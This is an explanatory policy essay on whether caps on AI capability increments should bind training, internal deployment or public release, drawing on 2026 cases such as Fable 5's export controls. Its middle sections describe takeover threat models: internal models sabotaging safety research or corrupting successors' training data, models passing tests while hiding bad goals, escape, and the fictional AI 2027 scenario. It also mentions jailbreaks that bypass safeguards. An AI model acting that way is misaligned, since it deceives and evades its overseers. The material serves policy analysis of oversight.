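# Whether increment limits on AI models can bind internal development as well as public release

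## What an increment limit is and where in a model's life it can apply

An increment limit is a rule that caps how much stronger a new AI model may be than the last permitted one, sets a minimum wait between models, or does both. It applies to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, which only a few companies build.

Suppose a government adopts an increment limit that lets each company offer the public one modestly stronger model a year. If the limit covers only what the public can use, a company may still train a model three steps ahead, then use it for research and to help build a model four steps ahead. Customers would see steady annual improvement while the strongest models stayed out of view. If the limit covers training, the company is not allowed to build the stronger models. The effect of a limit depends largely on whether it restricts release, use or training,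 and people who want a limit disagree about which it should restrict.

### One model, stage by stage

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because its developer, the US company Anthropic, published an account of what happened before anyone outside the company could use it. The account is in the model's system card, the long technical document that developers publish about a new model.

A model's development starts with a training run, the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. Mythos Preview first learned from a large mix of text (pretraining), then was trained further to act as an assistant. During training, Anthropic saved working copies of the unfinished model (snapshots) and kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. At this stage only the company's staff can use the model. Outsiders see almost nothing, except perhaps the chips and electricity that a very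 large run uses.

A rule at the training stage could forbid a company to start or continue a run above a certain size. It could not easily forbid a capability, because the developer chooses the amount of computing in advance but discovers the capability afterwards. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than most earlier releases, and it might have broken a capability cap before anyone could measure its capabilities.

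Another problem is deciding which computation to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only pretraining, because regulators would otherwise have to re-measure a model after every later adjustment. That recommendation is now outdated, because developers get much of a model's reasoning ability from later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts.

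Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic evaluated the model itself and also gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. These groups see the model because the company lets them, while everyone else has to wait for the system card. A rule could require certain tests, or require a passing result before the model moves to the next stage. Forbidding the tests would make little sense, because someone has to measure a model to find out whether it exceeds a cap.

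Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work rather than to examine it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide use inside the company on 24 February 2026. It first held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had not done for any earlier model, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company may let an internal model write code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Nobody outside receives the usual signals, such as user reports, press coverage or independent research. Anthropic's system card, which gives the February date, came out in April at the earliest.

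A rule could forbid all internal use of a model above the cap, forbid only particular jobs such as AI research, or impose a delay. Developers already have checks at this stage for their own purposes. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's Astra model was subject to a mandatory check before broader internal deployment, to see whether it behaved as its developers intended.

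Such a rule has to define "internal" carefully. Kwon and Casper count a deployment as internal only if the system is available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. By that definition, Mythos Preview would have stopped being internal when its first outside partner gained access, no matter how much Anthropic's engineers kept using it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, regardless of who else has access. The second definition is safer for a limit that has to bind inside a company, because a model doing this work stays covered after outsiders gain access.

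A limited release gives chosen outside partners, but not the general public, access to a model. Anthropic's tests had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so the company gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The public can read about the model but cannot test it. A rule could forbid limited release, exempt it, or treat it as public release. A careless exemption would let a company avoid the limit by calling a large commercial rollout a partner programme.

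Public release makes a model available to anyone, as a product, through a programming interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In this case, the public got a successor to Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for everybody and has safeguards that pass risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had started using Mythos Preview internally fifteen weeks before 9 June. A limit on public models would not have restricted anything the company did with Mythos Preview internally during those weeks.

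Once a model is public, anyone can probe it, and a rule can forbid a company from releasing one that is too strong or comes too soon. In 2026 the US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from public deployment, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

Fable 5 also makes it harder to say what "the public model" is. On cybersecurity tasks it performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, but where its safeguards do not trigger, it comes close to Mythos 5. One safeguard intercepts requests for help with building frontier models, so the public version is weaker in one of the areas where internal use has the largest consequences. A regulator comparing the two versions would reach different results depending on whether it looked at the weights or at what a customer can do.

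Some models may never reach the public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expects the most advanced future systems to work inside their companies for long periods, possibly for their whole service life. A rule that takes effect at release would not apply to a model that is never released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before public release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

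### The cap and the waiting period

The cap sets the maximum size of each step, and a small step keeps each new model close enough to the last that existing tests and safeguards still roughly apply. The waiting period is the minimum time between a company's steps, which gives people a chance to study one generation before they face the next. Under the plan in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, nobody may start training runs of size N+1 until safety researchers have had time to study models of size N and build tests from them.

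An increment limit needs both a cap on the size of each step and a minimum wait between steps. Without the wait, a company could take ten small steps in ten weeks, and if only the wait applied, it could take a step of any size after a year. Together, the two make total growth predictable. Steps of 50 per cent, taken once a year, reach slightly more than twice the starting point after two years and about 7.6 times after five.

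When a wait should start depends on who needs the time. Researchers inside the company can examine an unreleased model, so a wait for their benefit can start when training ends. Legislators, hospitals and security teams adjust to models they can use, or at least see, so a wait for their benefit has to start at public release. A nine-month wait would have ended in late November 2026 if counted from the first internal use of Mythos Preview, but would run until March 2027 if counted from the release of Fable 5.

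### The proposals of 2023

OpenAI's early versions of the increment limit concerned development. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit growth in the computing power they use to create new models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) It also suggested that developers might need independent review before they start to train future systems. A limit on computing power applies during training, whether the company later sells the model, uses it privately or deletes it.

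Later that year, three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a limit on capability this time. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation. This organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposal didn't distinguish between public and internal models, and a model can be at the frontier without being released.

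Neither text included a number or a method for measuring capability. Both belong to the history of the idea, although caps on training still have advocates. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argued for releasing successively stronger models so that people and institutions could adapt gradually. The two ideas are compatible as long as a company's internal model is nearly the same as the one it sells. If the company keeps a much stronger model to itself, the transition can be gradual for the public without being gradual inside the company.

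### Effective compute and AI research automation

Any cap needs a unit. The number of operations in a training run is the easiest thing to count, but it misses improvements in method. Effective compute includes them:

effective compute = computing power used in training × efficiency of the algorithms

In a worked example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that raw training compute grows about fourfold a year. Together, these rates would increase effective compute about twelvefold each year. Both are estimates from 2024 or earlier, so the combined figure is an illustration, not a forecast. If efficiency triples each year, a rule that lets raw computing power double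 annually would still allow effective compute to grow sixfold. Efficiency gains alone would use up a limit of threefold annual growth in effective compute, leaving no room for extra chips.

The efficiency term in the formula is hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms raised effective compute by more than four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over ten years, while raw computing power raised it by seven. But in the paper's own experiments, most of the innovations tested gave small gains that held at every scale and totaled less than tenfold. Other gains depended on the size of the training run, and the measured rate of progress depended strongly on which older algorithm was used as the baseline. Two honest auditors could therefore assign different effective compute to the same model.

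Better algorithms come from research, and AI models now do some of that research. AI research automation is the use of AI models to design, build and test further AI models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can mean that AI helps with one of these steps or that a team of AI researchers carries out all of them. For now it is partial and uneven. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but high-level planning is a tiny share of their output and people still set the priorities.

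The result could be a loop in which a model finds a way to train more efficiently, the next model is stronger for the same number of chips, and that model finds further improvements. This process, in which AI systems drive the development of successive, more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that a fully autonomous version was not happening. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, though shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it.

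Because of this loop, a company can obey a strict increment limit on its public models while its private models speed up its research. Substitution, the shift of computing power and staff from restricted work to unrestricted work, could speed it up further. If a company may not sell its stronger model this year, it can do research on the chips that would have served customers.

There are four positions on where the limit should apply. The first would limit only public release and leave training and internal use to the company. The second would limit the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one the public can use. The third would limit training runs, so that a company could not build a stronger model before the permitted time, whether for internal or public use. The fourth would limit internal use. The company could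 build the model but not use it for some or all real work, especially AI research, until it had met a condition or waited out a fixed period, such as the nine months after training floated in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

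## The case for limiting public release only

People who favour a release-only limit think most of the danger comes from outsiders and that release is the only stage a government can easily watch.

### Why restrict only release

Someone who wants to use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers needs access to the model. Before release, they would have to work for the developer, test the model for it or break into its systems, but after release almost anyone can try. Safeguards reduce this danger but don't remove it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards). It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. If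 so, the release date determines when most attackers can start trying to use those abilities.

The misuse risk from a release depends on how far the new model goes beyond the tools attackers already have, and a cap on each step limits that gap. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed the same comparison for judging jailbreaks, with a low severity score if weaker public models can already do as much. But this argument covers only outsiders' misuse of released models, not theft of the weights or damage a model does during internal use.

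A delay can also give defenders a head start. Attackers and defenders both want to use a model like Mythos 5 to find unknown flaws in widely used software. If defenders get the model first, they can find the flaws and distribute patches before attackers can run the same search. The delay has to be long enough for people to install the patches, which may take longer than finding the flaws. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration had a similar reason for staggering that release. The administration wanted US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

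The head start only helps defenders who have access. When a government order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, more than 40 security experts signed a letter of protest, Tech Brew reported. They warned that the ban took the best defensive AI away from teams racing to patch flaws. The ban cut off defenders as well as attackers, so the letter is weak evidence against a staged release. But OpenAI did object to a staged release in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), complaining that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The head-start argument is therefore much stronger when the wait before public release is short and many partners have access during it.

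Safety work is another reason not to limit internal use. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours, roughly a thousand A100 chips running for a month, on automated attacks against its own safeguards for GPT-5.6. It also used its own models to find and fix weaknesses faster. A strict ban on internal use could stop this work, but a narrower rule could exempt it, so the argument doesn't justify unlimited internal use for building the next model.

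Release is also hard to hide. The company announces it and signs up customers, and a regulator can buy access like anyone else. To check a rule on internal use, the regulator would need inspectors or the company's own records.

A company barred from training a stronger model could lose its lead to a foreign competitor that faces no such rule, whereas a release limit would let its research continue. President Trump shelved an earlier draft of his AI order in May 2026 and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even under a release limit, customers who can't get the new American model may choose a Chinese one. Concern about foreign competition is therefore a reason to limit release rather than training, but not a reason to prefer a release limit to no limit.

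### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the clearest existing design for government action at the release stage. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process, which works roughly like this:

1. Agencies measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
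2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access.
4. Public release follows, on a date the order leaves open.

The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partner stage usually comes first. The earlier draft asked companies to share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The final version's 30-day period is shorter but ends at a different event, so the cut may be smaller than it looks.

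The order is not an increment limit, because it has neither a cap nor a waiting period. The government gets access to a model at most thirty days before partners do, and a company could in principle send a much stronger model through the process every month. Still, the benchmark could provide a government measure of capability, which OpenAI's 2023 proposals lacked. It would need to cover more than hacking, because a model that was far better than its predecessor at AI research but no better at breaking into computers might not count as covered.

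Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. An essay in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a licence without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. A company that does not take part faces no penalty under the order, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

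The order also doesn't settle what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the government and the developer disagree about the results. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. It also casts doubt on the government's ability to do the testing well, because the administration has cut a third of the staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the bodies in charge.

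### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to restrict a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

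On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. The company then needed a licence to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and a source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

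The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. In Mayer Brown's view, controls on a model and controls on remote access to it are both new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the letter exceeds the department's powers.

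On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 so that a list of trusted organisations could use it again, as could foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to terms that included working with the government on release protocols for current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

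Whether the jailbreak justified the government's response is disputed. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the government withdrew a model without making the comparison with other models that the misuse argument depends on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* offers a different motive, relaying a report that officials suspected someone in China had gained access.

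OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a different kind of restriction. The model had not yet been released to the public, so nobody lost access, but most customers had to wait. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview for a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limit, but cited no legal order. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government, while The Information reported that the administration would approve customers case by case. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

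The documented effect on internal use and training is narrow. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Lutnick's second letter let them use Mythos 5 again two weeks later. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage that names these employees. The controls applied to foreign nationals, so they did not by themselves forbid American staff to use the models. Anthropic's June statements did not say whether American staff kept using the models or whether any training paused. For GPT-5.6, the government's request concerned the launch, and OpenAI kept testing the model during the preview. OpenAI did not mention any pause in training or internal use.

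Arel (2026) wrote in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* that the ban forced Anthropic to suspend its own access and probably slowed its research. Arel described the post as quickly written, low-confidence thoughts. The claim is plausible for teams with many foreign researchers, but it is an inference. Even if it is right, the slowdown came from a rule about nationality, and an ordinary release limit would have let those researchers keep working.

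The episode does support the argument that release is easy to check. Customers could see within hours that Fable 5 was gone, but the public still doesn't know whether an American engineer at Anthropic used it that weekend.

### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

By October, Adam Conner was describing the result as a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. He had already made the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step created a licence, but the government had forced one company's models off the market, asked another to hold back a launch and then given its approval. Other companies could infer that they would need approval too. The Foundation for American Innovation took a similar view in June in *What Should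 Be Done* (2026).

The label fits what happened, though the part about fear is inference. OpenAI said it cooperated because it considered a short preview the best route to a broad release within weeks, and both explanations could be true.

The framework is hard to judge because the White House has kept it secret. An official announced on 3 August that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to selected companies but did not let them photograph or scan it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner's article appeared on 13 October. Semafor reported that companies that officials never briefed may stay out because they know too little about it.

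Some of the framework's contents have leaked. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that it also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before release.

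Excluding open models is awkward for anyone who defends the framework as a way to prevent misuse. The case for checking a model before release is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening. One explanation for the exclusion is that many of the leading open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American process would do little about them. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. However, the exclusion also lets American developers of open models avoid review.

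The main practical advantage of limiting only public release is that outsiders can see when a company releases a model. Keeping the standard secret removes part of that advantage, because outsiders can't tell whether the model met the standard.

### Whether a release limit slows development indirectly

Some people who worry about internal models might still accept a release limit because they expect it to slow development too. The limit could lead to wider ones, take staff and user feedback away from the next model, or cut the revenue that pays for development.

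The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that limiting public release could be a first step. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues think the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of AI development. Within a month of the order, the government had moved from a voluntary process to compulsory controls and then to an agreement about Anthropic's future releases. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards against abuse. Anthropic also favours a statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

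But all of this concerns who may use a model and when. Trump's order states that it does not authorise licensing of development, and its review window became shorter during drafting. Reddie argues that policymakers are shifting their attention from whether a model should exist to who should have access to it. If that is right, the government may gain increasing control over release without ever restricting training.

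Requirements at release take resources from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. After the ban, it promised the government dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of those people and chips might otherwise have gone to the next model. The size of this effect is unknown. A long wait could weaken it, because a company that can't release for a year has less reason to hurry its safeguards.

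Losing user feedback seems to slow development less. OpenAI wanted feedback from its preview mainly to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays, which improves the product without necessarily making the next model stronger. The preview partners could provide some of that feedback, and a company can also learn from its employees.

Lost revenue is the most plausible way that a limit on public release could slow internal development over a long period, since frontier developers need a great deal of money for chips. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the ban, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the ban cut the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent, mainly because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government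 could switch off its best product at short notice. This forecast is about raising money and is not evidence that Anthropic bought fewer chips or postponed a training run.

Nineteen days is also too short to test the idea. Anthropic could still sell its older models, and a delay of a few weeks may even speed up research by freeing chips. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, with 60 for research and 40 set aside to serve a new model. If the release is delayed, the developer can move the 40 to research and increase its research computing by two-thirds. A year's delay would cost far more revenue and might eventually leave the company with fewer chips, unless investors were willing to fund a model that customers couldn't yet use. So a release limit could speed up development at first and slow it later, while the gap between the developer's internal and public models grows.

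## The case for limiting the gap between internal and public models

People who want to limit the gap between internal and public models think that holding back public models can make things worse, because the strongest models are then used where few people can see them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, gives the fullest version of this argument. It recommends delaying a public release only if development and internal deployment slow down too. The author holds this view tentatively and calls the essay less polished than usual.

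### Why a check at release may come too late

The essay is mainly about AI takeover, either by a model with goals that no human shares or by a model acting for a small group of people. It reduces the route to a takeover to a cycle:

1. A company starts using a new model internally. The staff and the model itself develop a stronger successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it internally, and the cycle starts again.

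The takeover happens after a public release, but testing each model before release may be too late to prevent it. By then, the earlier model has done the research that produced its successor and may have shaped the successor's goals. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned internal model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could manipulate safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the next model's training data.

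The essay gives reasons to doubt that the company could rely on testing the successor and refusing to release it. A model capable of taking over might also be capable of behaving well in tests, or of outmanoeuvring the people who want to hold it back. It would be extremely useful, and competitors might be close behind, so the pressure to release it would be strong. Even if the company held firm, the model might escape, or someone might steal the weights and release them.

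*AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group, adds dates to this story. A model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and one of its descendants kills humanity in 2030. In this scenario, a rule that took effect in 2030 would come too late. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

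Much depends on how well tests will work on such models. If a company could reliably tell that a successor had bad goals, it could delete the successor and go back to an older model, so a check before release would come in time. One reader commented under the essay that a takeover from inside the company is a much greater risk than one after release, though the essay says a takeover from inside would require a more capable model. If the reader is right, a release check is even weaker, because the harm could come before any release.

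### What delay costs people outside

Delaying release also limits experience of the strongest models to a few people. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The public uses models that are months behind, which is one reason nobody responds effectively. According to the essay, earlier release would spread power more widely and give outsiders better tools for safety research, working out what is true and reaching agreements.

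*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) made an earlier version of this argument. Kokotajlo predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would hide their strongest system while using it to automate research, for fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash, spur competitors or lead the government to shut the project down. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who was already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Congress might hear nothing. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, although the Soviet Union found out about it. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and hardly anyone else could correct them.

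So far, companies have been more open than this, as Anthropic was about Mythos Preview. But the public couldn't try the model, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious loss in its essay. It guesses that a limited release to chosen partners misses most of the benefits of a public one, because wide use reveals more about a model's abilities and makes more people aware of them.

### How feedback widens the gap

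A simple calculation shows how a release limit could widen the gap. Suppose an increment limit lets public models gain 1 unit of capability a year. Nothing limits the company's internal models, which speed up its research as they improve. Internal capability, I, starts at 0 and grows at this rate:

growth in I = 1 + 0.5 × I units a year

The 1 is the progress the company would make without help from its models, and 0.5 × I is the extra progress the models add. After t years, I equals 2 × (e^(0.5t) − 1), where e is about 2.718.

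| Years | Public capability | Internal capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The public is about two months behind the company after one year and 14 months behind after three. Without the feedback, internal capability would also grow by 1 unit a year and the gap would stay at zero.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The gap after three years is only about 0.5 units with a value of 0.1, but about 16 with a value of 1. The equation also assumes that nothing else holds research back. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. Limits like this could weaken the feedback, at least until the company finds a way round them.

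The gap can grow even without a release limit. Suppose the company releases every model three months after starting to use it internally. With the same equation, the gap grows from about 0.4 units after one year to about 1.1 after three, because the company makes more progress in each three-month period than in the one before.

*Model access for third-parties* (2026) makes this point with figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model would make software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older would make it perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the best internal model would make it 84 times as fast, and the older one 9 times. The paper says these forecasts probably overstate the gap for most outsiders, whose work benefits less from AI than software research does.

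If a cap allowed the internal model to be at most 1 unit ahead of the public one, the company would reach that limit after about 21 months. From then on, its internal models could gain only 1 unit a year, like its public models, and after three years internal capability would be 4 units instead of 7.

But this works only because the example also limits public release. If the company could release models at any pace, it could stay within the cap by releasing stronger models sooner, without slowing internal development. Some supporters of a gap limit would accept that outcome because their main concern is secrecy. Those who want an increment limit to slow internal development would need to limit public release as well as the gap.

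### Misuse, distillation and faster rivals

The essay's author has doubts about releasing models sooner, most obviously because attackers would get them sooner too. But the author thinks the risk of a catastrophe from misuse of Mythos-level models is quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. For stronger models, the author expects delay to reduce misuse in the short term, have an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably do harm in the long term.

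The long-term case for limiting the gap rests on two ideas. Gradual release lets society learn about each model's dangers and gives more defenders access. Future superintelligent systems may also invent the worst weapons, and if so, today's specific defences matter less than how well society has handled AI in general. Biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but a company can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. Refusing requests to find software flaws, by contrast, hinders both attackers and defenders.

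The experience with Mythos Preview gives some support to delaying release. According to Anthropic, in the first weeks of the partner programme the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than defenders could patch them. If attackers had had the model then, they could have looked for the same flaws. This suggests that a release would have done more than trivial harm, though it doesn't show that the harm would have been catastrophic, which is the risk the essay discusses.

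The essay concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models permanently well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have a large advantage. This would require great discipline from a company and lose it a lot of revenue. If the company later gave in and released a much stronger model, society would face a sudden jump in publicly available capabilities. People who mainly fear criminals may still prefer this strategy, but those who mainly fear the company or its models have reason to reject it.

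A second doubt is that early release would help rival developers, which the author thinks may be its biggest disadvantage. Rivals could use the released model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Both would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and shorten the leader's head start, which it might otherwise have used for safety work. The author guesses that the benefits of early release are still greater than the harms, but gives no estimate of either.

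Kokotajlo once opposed openness because it could make rivals race harder, but later concluded that they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, whether or not the American public does. This second point is less convincing for competition between American companies, which probably know less about each other's work than a foreign intelligence service would.

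A developer can block requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so that rivals get less help from its models. But that developer could release every model on the day training finished and still have a large gap between how much its internal and public models help with AI research.

### Delaying development along with release

The essay mainly recommends that any delay in releasing a model come with limits inside the company. If a government wanted three more months before a model's release, the company would also have to stop developing stronger models and limit its internal use of the existing one for those three months. In the calculation above, a complete pause in both internal development and public release would leave the gap unchanged.

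In practice, a pause would not stop all development. Researchers could still plan experiments, prepare data and test ideas on small models, and the company might move ahead quickly once the pause ended. The government would also have to check what the company was training and using, so this remedy needs most of the same inspections as a direct limit on development.

By this standard, the American restrictions of 2026 were badly designed. The essay notes that the export controls on Fable 5 may have delayed internal deployment but did not delay development. The author is wary of making developers liable for serious harm for a similar reason. A company that has to pay for harm to outsiders may wait longer to release its models to customers, but it would have little reason to use them less internally if that use caused no direct harm. The author accepts that a release delay could be a useful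 step towards wider limits, and asks people who support a delay for that reason to say so.

### Releasing a model before using it for AI research

The essay suggests a stricter rule for models that can do all or nearly all AI research. The company would have to release such a model to the public before using it for its own AI research.

Combined with a cap on public release, this rule would also limit internal development. If a company may release only one modest improvement a year, its researchers can't work with anything stronger than the latest release. The company could still train a better model, but it couldn't use that model to help build the next one until the public had it.

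If this rule had also covered weaker models, Anthropic would have had to choose in February 2026, when wide internal use of Mythos Preview began, between releasing the model and keeping it out of its AI research until June. The essay's version of the rule would probably not have applied, because Anthropic wrote in June that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing research goals.

When a company uses its own model, employees may notice problems that short tests miss. The essay gives this objection some weight but favors starting real use somewhere less sensitive than AI research. A coding assistant that behaves strangely in an ordinary business can do damage, but it has no access to the training of the next frontier model.

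The rule is harder to defend for a model that is too dangerous to release. Its developer might want to use it for safety research or to fix software flaws, and could argue that banning this makes everyone less safe. The essay's answer is that a model too risky to use inside or outside the company may also be too risky to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the period before release an "adaptation buffer" because it can give defenders a head start. A release-first rule could keep that head start if it exempted defensive work. Security firms would get the model first, then the public, and finally the company's AI researchers.

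The rule would also have to define when a company has released a model. If releasing Fable 5 with safeguards allowed Anthropic's researchers to use the same weights without them, the company would satisfy the rule and keep its advantage. Charnock and colleagues point out that further training can change internal systems continuously, so a regulator would also have to decide how much change makes a new model that needs its own release.

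Companies already have a commercial reason to release models quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), explains that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Delaying the release cuts into that period. But the better a model is at AI research, the more a company gains by keeping it from competitors. AI Frontiers expects this incentive to grow as models approach human performance on technical work, and that companies may never release some important systems.

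### Sharing internal models with rival companies

Another proposal, internal model transparency, is meant to change that incentive. Once a company uses a model internally, it would also have to serve the model to researchers at rival companies, but it would not have to share weights, code or training methods.

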